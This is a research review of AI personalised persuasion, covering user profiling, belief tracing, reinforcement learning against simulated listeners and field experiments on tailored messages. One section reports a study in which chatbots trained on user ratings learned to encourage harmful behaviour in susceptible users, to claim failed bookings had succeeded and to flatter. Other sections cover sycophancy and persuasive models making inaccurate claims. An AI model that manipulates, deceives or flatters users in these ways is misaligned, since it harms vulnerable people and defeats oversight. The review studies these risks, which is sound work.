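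Such profiles are useful only if people respond differently from one another and each person responds fairly consistently. *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (2012) reports two experiments that repeatedly exposed the same participants to influence strategies. For many participants, the estimated effect of a strategy was negative even though its average effect was positive. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, which ran over three weekly sessions, so passing moods are an unlikely explanation. Personality measures accounted for only a small part of the variation. A system that records a person's responses may therefore learn more about what persuades them than one that infers personality traits such as extraversion.

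*Personalizing persuasive technologies* distinguishes between explicit profiles, built from questionnaires, and implicit profiles, built from behaviour. *Adaptive persuasive systems* describes a two-week experiment with 73 people in which researchers used a questionnaire to choose text messages that discouraged snacking. Messages matched to a person's answers reduced snacking more than random or deliberately mismatched ones. In *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, Kaptein used a Bayesian method to build profiles from behaviour and reported higher revenue than with a non-adaptive system.

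The trial by Kaptein and van Halteren is more informative about what the learning itself contributes. It ran from January to July 2011 with 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service, who wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Users who had not uploaded data for three or six days received an email reminder. Some reminders added a line that appealed to scarcity, to the authority of experts or to what other users did. An email counted as successful if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

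| Group | Successful reminders | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder only | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Authority appeal only, the favourite in a pretest | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random mix | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Adaptive choice | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder had the highest raw success rate, but the overall differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The evidence for the adaptive system comes from a model of how success changed over time. Reminders became less effective as users received more of them, but this decline was slower in the adaptive group than in the groups that got only plain reminders or only authority appeals. The difference in decline between the adaptive group and the random-mix group could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

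Only that last comparison tests learning, because both groups received varied messages but the system used individual profiles to choose them for only one group. Variety alone may explain much of the benefit. The system also had little chance to learn, because each user received about nine reminders, spread over four kinds of message, and the starting estimates counted for only about as much as one and a half emails. A chatbot can collect far more responses, but most are less clear-cut than an upload.

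### Predicting changed minds from a Reddit history

Language models offer a different way to use information about other people. A bandit learns only from the messages it has tried and their results, whereas a language model can use what someone has written to estimate how that person will react to an argument nobody has used before. Researchers have worked towards this in dialogue for some years. *Persuasion for Good* (2019) analysed conversations in which one human tried to persuade another, and found signs that the best strategy depends on the listener's psychological background.

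*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The forum therefore supplies thousands of arguments along with the poster's own verdict, and many posters have years of other posts on Reddit. The researchers kept 1,676 opinion posts by people with at least 15 earlier posts or comments. Each had at least one comment that earned a delta and one that did not. In the test set, the average post had about 2.5 successful comments and 35 unsuccessful ones.

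Their system works in three steps:

1. **Retrieve.** A small language model reads the opinion post and writes a search query about something the post leaves out. For a post on healthcare policy, it might ask whether the author puts individual autonomy above collective benefit. A search program then finds the author's most relevant earlier writing.
2. **Write a profile.** A second small model condenses this material into a few bullet points, such as that the author distrusts simplistic advice.
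3. **Predict.** A third model, instructed to take on the author's identity, reads the profile, the post and one comment, then answers yes or no to whether the comment would change the author's mind.

The researchers had the second model write 16 profiles from the same material, checked which ones led to the best predictions for comments whose outcome they already knew, and trained the model to write profiles like those. This way, nobody had to judge what makes a good profile. They trained the first model in a similar way, rewarding queries that found useful records. They then tested the system on people who did not appear in the training data.

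| Predicting model | F1 without profile | F1 with profile | AUC without profile | AUC with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Zaman and Garimella also used F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of successful comments for which the model answers "yes".

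AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks comments by persuasiveness. If one comment that changed someone's mind and one that did not are picked at random, AUC is the probability that the model gives the successful one the higher score. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

F1 depends on how readily a model predicts "yes", while AUC does not. Suppose 10 of 100 comments changed the author's mind. If a model predicts "yes" for only two comments, both correctly, its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 20 percent, for an F1 of 0.33. If the model keeps the same ranking but predicts "yes" for its top 15 comments, six of them correctly, precision falls to 40 percent and recall rises to 60 percent. F1 rises to 0.48, even though the model uses no new information about anyone.

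On the 70B model, F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.47, almost as much as in this example, while AUC rose by only 0.03. Given a successful and an unsuccessful comment, the model would pick the successful one about 65 times in 100 without knowing the author's history and 68 times with a profile. Some of the gain in F1 therefore probably comes from a better threshold for answering "yes". On GPT-4o mini, F1 rose slightly while AUC fell slightly. The profiles do seem to carry some information about the person, since AUC improved on both Llama models, but most of the models' predictive ability came from the post and the comment alone.

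When Park and colleagues switched the predictor to the stronger GPT-5, F1 rose from 0.372 to 0.379. They had trained the other components for GPT-4o mini and expect larger gains from retraining them, but considered that too expensive. For now, the result gives little reason to think that a stronger model automatically makes better use of a profile.

Performance depended heavily on how the system used a person's history. Giving GPT-5 the retrieved posts without turning them into a profile cut its F1 to 0.17, and with GPT-4o mini, profiles limited to demographic traits did far worse than no profile. In a side experiment on longer exchanges, a profile was more useful than the earlier turns of the discussion, and adding those turns to the profile lowered F1 on both Llama models. This counts somewhat against the idea that a live conversation is the best source of clues, although what strangers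 write to each other on a forum may reveal less than answers to a chatbot's questions.

Another of the paper's findings casts doubt on whether the profiles describe the person. The researchers scored each past post by how much it improved a given model's predictions. The rankings of any two models were almost uncorrelated, and their top five posts had only one or two in common. Different models should mostly agree on the most useful posts if those posts reveal what persuades a person. The scores may be noisy, or each profile may be a set of hints that suits one model rather than a description of the person who wrote the posts.

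The system also does not estimate persuadability as defined above, because it predicts only whether a post's author will award a delta after a comment, not what the author would have thought without it. Nobody assigned comments to authors at random. People who post on ChangeMyView have also asked for counterarguments, unlike someone who asks a chatbot about sleep. A missing delta may mean only that the author never read the comment. Park and colleagues used only past discussions, so they did not test whether messages chosen by the system would change more minds.

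### Following a belief through a conversation

A delta, like a purchase, shows only how an exchange ended. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured how people's beliefs changed during the conversation. American participants talked to GPT-5, which argued against whichever side the person leaned towards and was allowed to lie. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after every message from GPT-5 and at the end.

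The researchers then looked for patterns in 84 conversations about the proposition "Social media are making people stupid." On average, one group of 44 people ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position, while the other 40 people ended about 44 points closer. The second group shifted a lot early on, then moved partway back before settling. If this pattern is common, a system that judges a message by the immediate reaction will overestimate the message's lasting effect.

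There is not yet enough evidence to conclude that there are two types of people. The clustering method returns as many groups as the researchers ask for, and they asked for two. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the split was largely driven by how far people moved overall. People who started out agreeing more strongly were also more likely to be in the group that shifted, perhaps because their agreement had more room to drop. Each person had only one conversation about one proposition, so nobody knows whether those who held firm on social media would also hold firm on a sleep supplement.

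The researchers also scored GPT-5's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility. People who received more emotional messages were more likely to be in the group whose views shifted. In a separate sample of 32 people, appeals to credibility were associated with less persuasion, as they were in 750 older debates. These findings are correlations, because GPT-5 chose its messages in response to what people wrote. People who were harder to persuade may have prompted it to claim expertise more often.

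Moore and colleagues then built an artificial listener that explicitly tracks its beliefs with a Bayesian network, a diagram of connected statements, each with a probability, in which a change to one affects the others. For example, the proposition about social media might depend on the statement that short videos reduce people's attention span. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into claims and rates each one for its direction, relevance and style. The program adjusts the probabilities accordingly, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

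To make the adjustment, the system gives each claim a force *f*, which reflects its relevance and how well its style suits this listener, and a direction *u* between −1 and 1. A supporting claim multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + *f* × *u*. Suppose the listener gives the statement about attention span a probability of 40 percent, then hears a claim with *f* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.8. The odds are multiplied by 1.4, rising from 0.67 to 0.93, which is a probability of 48 percent. The network then passes part of this change on to the main proposition.

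Another language model rated, from 0 to 100, how human the resulting conversations and belief changes looked. The Bayesian listener scored 81, real participants scored 80, and an ordinary language model playing the listener scored 65.

Simulating a listener who seems human is much easier than reproducing a specific person, and there is little evidence that a system can reproduce a specific person. In a second test, the researchers gave each simulated listener a real participant's reported starting beliefs, ran the conversation, and compared the result with the outcome of a real conversation that began from matching beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian listener, 0.145 for both versions of the ordinary language model, and 0.151 when the researchers used the result from another person with similar starting beliefs as the prediction.

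The Bayesian listener beats the ordinary models by about a quarter of a percentage point, and Moore and colleagues call the result a "pilot signal". Doing slightly better than another human is also a modest achievement, because a simulation can do so by predicting average answers, which avoid the quirks in any one person's answers.

The network probably doesn't capture individuals in any depth, because language models supplied its statements and the strength of the links between them, and a real person contributes only a set of starting beliefs. Each simulated listener also receives one of three personas, receptive to logic, emotion or authority. In terms of the beta example, the network is a detailed prior with very little updating from the person it is supposed to represent.

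The Bayesian listener may still be useful as a practice audience. Moore and colleagues also tested the simulated listeners with a "naive" persuader, which only repeated that the proposition was true or false. The ordinary language models changed their views more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5. One listener's agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3 to 92 percent, even though the persuader kept saying the proposition was false. Among six persuaders, the naive one ranked first or second with the ordinary models and last with the Bayesian listener. It was not tested on the human participants, so the researchers are assuming that it would not persuade people. If they are right, a company that rehearsed its sales assistant on ordinary language models would wrongly conclude that repetition is one of the best ways to sell.

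## How can a chatbot be trained to adapt its persuasion as it talks?

Reinforcement learning is the kind of post-training that rewards a system for actions that score well. For a persuasive chatbot, the actions are its messages, and the simplest score is whether the person agreed in the end.

That score covers the whole conversation, so it reveals little about individual messages. Suppose the assistant sends the woman with the sleep trouble six messages and she buys the supplement. The question about what worries her or the word "herbal" may have persuaded her, and the fourth message may have nearly put her off, but the score rewards all six equally. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The useless messages average out over enough conversations, but that can take a great many, and if almost every conversation ends the same way, there is little to compare. The fitness reminders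 that Kaptein and van Halteren tested largely avoided the problem because each email had its own result, whereas a question in a conversation can take effect three messages later.

### A score after every reply

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, got around the problem by using a language model as the listener, because a program can read a model's reaction directly. Each simulated listener has a hidden profile, which includes one of four kinds of resistance:

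- **Entrenched belief:** the listener is certain and needs evidence.
- **Identity threat:** the position is part of who the listener is, so changing it has to involve no loss of face.
- **Autonomy resistance:** the listener dislikes pressure, however good the argument, and needs to feel free to choose.
- **Ambivalent avoidance:** the listener has mixed feelings and needs help sorting them out.

In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade a senior doctor to give up a sepsis protocol that he helped pioneer. The persuading model is given the situation and its own goal, but not the fact that any hint of an administrative motive will make the doctor more resistant. Yet its strongest real argument is administrative necessity.

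After each of the listener's replies, the program puts three yes-or-no questions to a copy of the listener. They ask whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener has become more open to the proposal. The answers never enter the conversation. For each question, the program subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", and the average of the three results is the belief score *B*, which lies between −1 and 1. The reward for turn *t* is half the change in that score:

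*r*ₜ = (*B*ₜ − *B*ₜ₋₁) ÷ 2

The reward depends on the change in the listener's belief score, so the persuader gets no credit for a listener who was receptive from the start. In one test conversation, a lab manager tries to get a senior scientist to register a study plan and repeat an experiment before publishing. The belief score stays near −0.98 for two turns. When the manager then proposes a concrete 30-day procedure, the score rises to 0.45 and the message receives a reward of about 0.72. The next message leaves the decision to the scientist and receives another 0.24.

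The training adds these rewards, at a reduced weight, to a score for the final outcome. Full acceptance earns 3 points, conditional acceptance 1, no decision −1 and rejection −3, and another language model raises or lowers the total according to how good the strategy was. The turn rewards always add up to half the difference between the first and last belief scores, so the persuader gains nothing by prolonging a conversation.

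Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in this way and tested it on 120 new scenarios.

| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same small model before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Best untrained model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| Trained on belief changes only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
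| Trained on final outcome and strategy only | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Trained on all of these | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

The gain came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision, and rejections also rose. The comparison left out the most capable models of 2026, so the small model may not outperform them.

The belief reward also worked only in moderation. When its weight was doubled, the best version of the model left listeners with equally high belief scores but won full acceptance only 30 percent of the time. Too much reward for making people receptive gives a model little incentive to ask them to commit.

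The trained model usually asked about the listener's concerns before arguing. About 80 percent of its opening messages contained an open question about those concerns, and practical details and requests for commitment peaked in the middle of the conversation. The instructions given to all the persuaders advised asking about concerns before arguing, and the strategy score rewarded doing so. The model therefore more likely learned to apply this advice well than discovered the approach itself, although Liu and colleagues write that it acquired the pattern without explicit instruction.

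It is also unclear whether the questions persuade people. When the researchers classified 5,108 messages, open questions were associated with the largest rises in the belief score but had no significant association with acceptance. Spelling out who would do what by when had the strongest association with acceptance, at 16 percentage points, but the worst association with the belief score.

### How much rests on the simulated listener

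Every listener in these experiments was a language model, and Liu and colleagues have not tested the trained model on people. They tested it in 60 of the scenarios on two language models that had not been listeners in its training. It won full acceptance 75 percent of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna as the listener and 45 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 52 percent for the listener from its training. It beat the other persuaders each time, so what it had learned was not limited to persuading one model.

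But how often listeners with the same kind of resistance accepted depended on which model played them. Listeners whose identity was at stake accepted 80 percent of the time when GPT-5.6 Luna played them and 30 percent when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. When the training model played the listeners, ambivalent ones were by far the hardest to persuade, accepting 12.5 percent of the time, but they accepted half the time or more with the other two models. These groups are small, but the differences are large enough to cast doubt on any claim about which approach suits which type of person.

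The simulator matters even more in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026), which describes a system that asks for charity donations. After every exchange, the system re-estimates the listener's personality and uses the estimate to choose among 27 strategies. Versions with the personality estimate generally earned higher rewards than those without it. Penalizing the system when listeners agreed and then changed their minds also reduced such reversals.

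But a language model wrote the listener's replies, and it did not play a fixed personality that the system could discover. The rewards came from three small statistical models rather than from donations. In real donation conversations, those models explained about 16 percent of the variation in how much people gave, 6 percent in changes of mind and 1 percent in agreement. A system that earns high rewards this way may only have learned to get high scores from weak predictors.

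Benchmarks for personalised persuasion have a similar weakness. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on changing simulated people's opinions, helping them with psychological problems and getting them to agree to everyday requests. In the opinion debates, giving the persuader the listener's profile and telling it to plan accordingly raised the average score for effect by 18 percent. Some of that gain may not come from knowing the person. Even a deliberately wrong profile raised DeepSeek-v3.2's score from 4.81 to 5.17 on a nine-point scale, while the right one raised it to 5.87. With everyday requests, though, the wrong profile made the model slightly less effective.

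One language model both played the listeners and scored the conversations. To check the simulation, the researchers had five people hold 50 conversations with a persuader, then repeated the conversations with simulated versions of those people. The real and simulated scores had a correlation between 0.45 and 0.50, so the simulated scores accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the real ones. Five people are also too few to show how well the simulation works for people in general.

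Simulated users also tend to be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in tasks where an AI agent helps a user. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier research that found simulated users predictable and cooperative. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites other studies which found that testing with simulators hides differences between demographic groups, a particular problem for a system meant to adapt to different people. None of this work concerned persuasion, but in the tests by Moore and colleagues, ordinary language models gave in to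 mere repetition.

### Adaptation that nobody requested

A chatbot can learn to influence users even if its developers only want to satisfy them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the about 128,000 opening situations they generated, the user discusses a personal problem such as drinking, tries to book something through a system that returns an error, asks whether to try something harmful, or brings up politics.

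The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of these situations. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, another language model rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot to respond more as it had in the best-rated conversations and less as it had in the worst. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users to drink if they wanted encouragement, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

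At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. For the conversations about personal problems, the researchers therefore made most users reward good advice and only a minority reward harmful encouragement. Each user had a short background, like the notes a chatbot might keep in memory, and the backgrounds of the susceptible minority implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It learned this without being instructed to tell the two groups apart, because treating them differently earned the highest ratings. The result also held when the backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible.

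Standard tests did not reveal the problem. After training in which 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores for flattery and toxic language were no different from before. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking.

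Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, but the experiment tested only 2024 models and simulated users. The researchers decided in advance which users would reward bad advice, so the experiment cannot show how common such people are or how easily a chatbot could recognise them. It does suggest that average ratings are a poor safeguard, because a chatbot can serve 98 percent of its users properly and exploit the rest.

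### Flattery and engagement

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a milder form of the same problem. The chatbot moves towards the user's opinion instead of moving the user towards a sponsor's goal, but it can still strengthen a false belief. OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, blames training that rewards affirmation and short-term approval.

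The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right is not flattery. They examined three possible sources:

- **Human ratings:** in three collections of human judgements, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was justified.
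- **AI judges:** the researchers trained a small model with AI judges that favoured values such as supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent when the judges favoured the opposite values. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.
- **User profiles:** placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

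The third result is the most relevant to adaptive persuasion. Another person's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to whether the profile matched the user. However, the profiles and questions were synthetic, and the effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the question.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training raised the models' error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when users stated a belief.

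Companies have also trained chatbots on the behaviour of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1 percent of messages receive one, so the researchers trained a scoring model to predict the reactions, then trained the chatbot to write messages that would score highly. In a live test, the most strongly optimised version received 28 percent more Love reactions, but its tone became more bubbly and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much of this training, the chatbot ended messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The scoring model also gave lower scores to justified refusals.

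*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta researchers trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be more engaging. Human annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and other models predicted whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

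An operator can get a similar effect without retraining the model. *SAGE* (2026) describes a chatbot whose operator tests up to three new system prompts at a time on real users, once the prompts have passed a clinical review. After about 48 hours, the operator keeps whichever prompt brings the most people back the next day, then starts again.

These systems learned from real people how to please them or keep them talking, which is different from learning how to change a belief or sell a product. The tests also compared averages, which would not reveal a chatbot that treated a small group of users differently, as the one in the experiment by Williams and colleagues did.

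### From simulated listeners to real people

Liu and colleagues' method relied on a belief score, which does not exist for a human listener. A company could ask people to rate their agreement after every message, as Moore and colleagues did, but few customers would tolerate that for long. Without those ratings, the company would have only indirect signs, such as whether the person replies.

Researchers have tested persuasion training on people in a simpler form. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political issues. The texts were personalised, except in a control group that read neutral ones. The researchers began with a small model that they had trained on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing persuasive tasks. Further training on persuasive arguments increased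 its effect on readers' opinions by 0.30 standard deviations. A third stage, which taught the model to prefer the more successful of two arguments, added only 0.03, and that difference was not statistically significant. Participants read finished texts, so the model could not respond to anything they thought. (The next section covers much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested persuasion training on people.)

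Learning from live conversations is also an older idea. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Tran, Alikhani and Litman on learning "user-specific persuasive dialogue policies through online interactions". Kaptein and van Halteren's reminder system also learned from individual real people, but it did not clearly outperform a random mix.

Developers can therefore train a chatbot to adapt its persuasion to simulated listeners, but success with them does not show that it would persuade a particular real person. A convincing test would be to train a chatbot on real people's reactions, then randomly assign new people to talk to either that chatbot or the same model without the training. A third group could talk to the trained chatbot while it used someone else's profile. If the chatbot persuaded this group as well as the first, its success would not depend on knowing the individual.

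## Does tailoring a message to the person make AI more persuasive?

To test whether knowing about the woman with the sleep trouble helps the assistant sell her supplements, researchers would have to compare its tailored pitch with the best pitch it could make knowing nothing about her. Many experiments make a different comparison. Some compare a tailored AI message with a human one, which mixes the effect of tailoring with the effect of using AI. Others compare a message that fits the person with one written for someone with opposite traits, which may only show that a mismatched message is less persuasive than a generic one.

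### The 81 percent figure

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is an often-quoted study by a team that includes two of the researchers behind the e-book experiment. In it, 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates against either another participant or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

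GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2 percent compared with a human opponent who had no personal data. The last column of the table converts the odds to percentages, assuming that 30 percent of people who debate such a human end up above a given level of agreement.

| Opponent | Odds of higher agreement, compared with a human without data | Share above the given level |
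|---|---|---|
| Human without data | – | 30% |
| Human with data | 15.7% lower (not significant) | 27% |
| GPT-4 without data | 21.9% higher (not significant) | 34% |
| GPT-4 with data | 81.2% higher | 44% |

Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the data raised the odds by roughly 49 percent. The original paper reported this difference as just statistically significant (*P* = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The correct value is *P* = 0.07, and the plausible range runs from a 2.9 percent fall in the odds to a 127.6 percent rise. With 150 debates in each group, the experiment could not establish whether personal data made GPT-4 far more persuasive or made no difference.

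Later papers have often described the result differently. Dalmiere and colleagues give the 81.2 percent as the advantage over "a persuader operating without personalization data". The human opponents did lack that data, but most readers will take the phrase to mean the same AI without it. A review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), names the right baseline but infers that personalisation was crucial because GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans only when it had the data. That does not follow, because one result can be statistically significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other.

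### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

The other main evidence for an advantage is *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which reports seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants. The researchers had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write, for example, one iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", then checked whether extraverts preferred the first. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

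Six of the seven sub-studies had no generic message for comparison. If extraverts prefer the extraverted ad to the introverted one, Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the first won them over or the second put them off. In the final sub-study, 297 people whose personality the researchers already knew saw both a generic ad and one written for their most pronounced trait. Based on only the first ad each person saw, people shown a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more than people shown a generic one. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both ads, the gap was $58. For Nike sneakers, neither comparison showed a significant difference.

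*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports a larger test, with 8,587 Americans. Most read one message of about 200 words from GPT-4 on one of four political issues. Some messages were tailored to between one and nine of the reader's attributes, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Others were tailored to attributes the reader did not have, and others were written to persuade anyone. A control group read no message.

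| Message | Average shift compared with no message, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the reader | 4.83 |
| Tailored to the wrong attributes | 3.12 |
| Written for anyone | 6.20 |

The tailored message did not differ significantly from either the generic message or the wrongly tailored one. The generic message did significantly better than the wrongly tailored one, so without the generic message for comparison, the harm of bad tailoring could have looked like a benefit of good tailoring. Tailoring the message to more attributes did not help either.

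A similar pattern appears when very small amounts of real money are at stake. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six social media posts from cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and humans wrote the rest. The tailored posts were aimed at the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity.

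In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts earned no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts earned less. In the second, with 642 people, each tailored post received an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus and each generic post 11.1 percent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Those averages combine human and AI posts. The second experiment reused the AI posts from the first, but its human posts were new, written by people addressing readers like themselves. In both experiments, readers of AI posts neither liked the tailored versions more than the generic ones nor found them more persuasive. The second experiment is therefore weak evidence that tailoring by AI raises donations.

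### Tailoring compared with training, prompting and facts

The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position, and the researchers compared people's views afterwards with those of a control group.

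The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In the first experiment, they gave the model the person's starting opinion on a 100-point scale and a written explanation of it. Later, they trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other items, such as age, party and trust in AI. They also built a personalised version of the training method described below. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

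| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion-trained scoring model, for open models | 2.32 |
| The same, for commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
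| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion training on people at large scale, which the simulated experiments did not do. They trained the scoring model on 56,283 real conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the 9,000 or so most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

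For commercial models, which already have extensive training, the scoring model added only 0.63 points, not much more than personalisation did. The effect of personalisation is therefore small compared with that of the best methods, but not compared with that of every method.

Of the eight strategies, instructing the model to use facts worked best. Two of the others were forms of tailoring, one drawing out the person's views before arguing and the other appealing to the person's core moral values. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between all the experimental conditions.

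Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. In the roughly 500 conversations that the researchers identified as likely to be the most persuasive, the average shift was 15.9 points and 29.7 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent overall. The errors are probably a by-product rather than the reason people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up its information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

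### When tailoring backfires

In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), tailoring made a chatbot less persuasive. In the study, 407 people in Britain made a budget decision about a flood barrier in a fictional city. They read a recommendation from experts, then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant gave everyone the same arguments, but for some people it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and with some it was warm, using praise and emojis.

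The neutral, untailored assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either tailoring or warmth alone weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. Neither tailoring nor warmth, alone or together, had a detectable effect on decisions. In every group, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

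This assistant announced that it was tailoring its explanation to the person's background, which a sponsor would be unlikely to do, and it added analogies that had nothing to do with the budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these may have diluted the arguments or made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them. When they controlled for the length and readability of the answers, tailoring alone no longer had a significant effect. But tailoring had changed both, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of tailoring from the effects of length and readability.

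*Tailored Truths* (2025) also found that a chatbot that personalised its side of a debate was less persuasive than a simple one. A system that combined personalisation with made-up statistics was more persuasive than either. The personal data may have been necessary for that result, but the combined system also used several models working together, which the simple chatbot did not.

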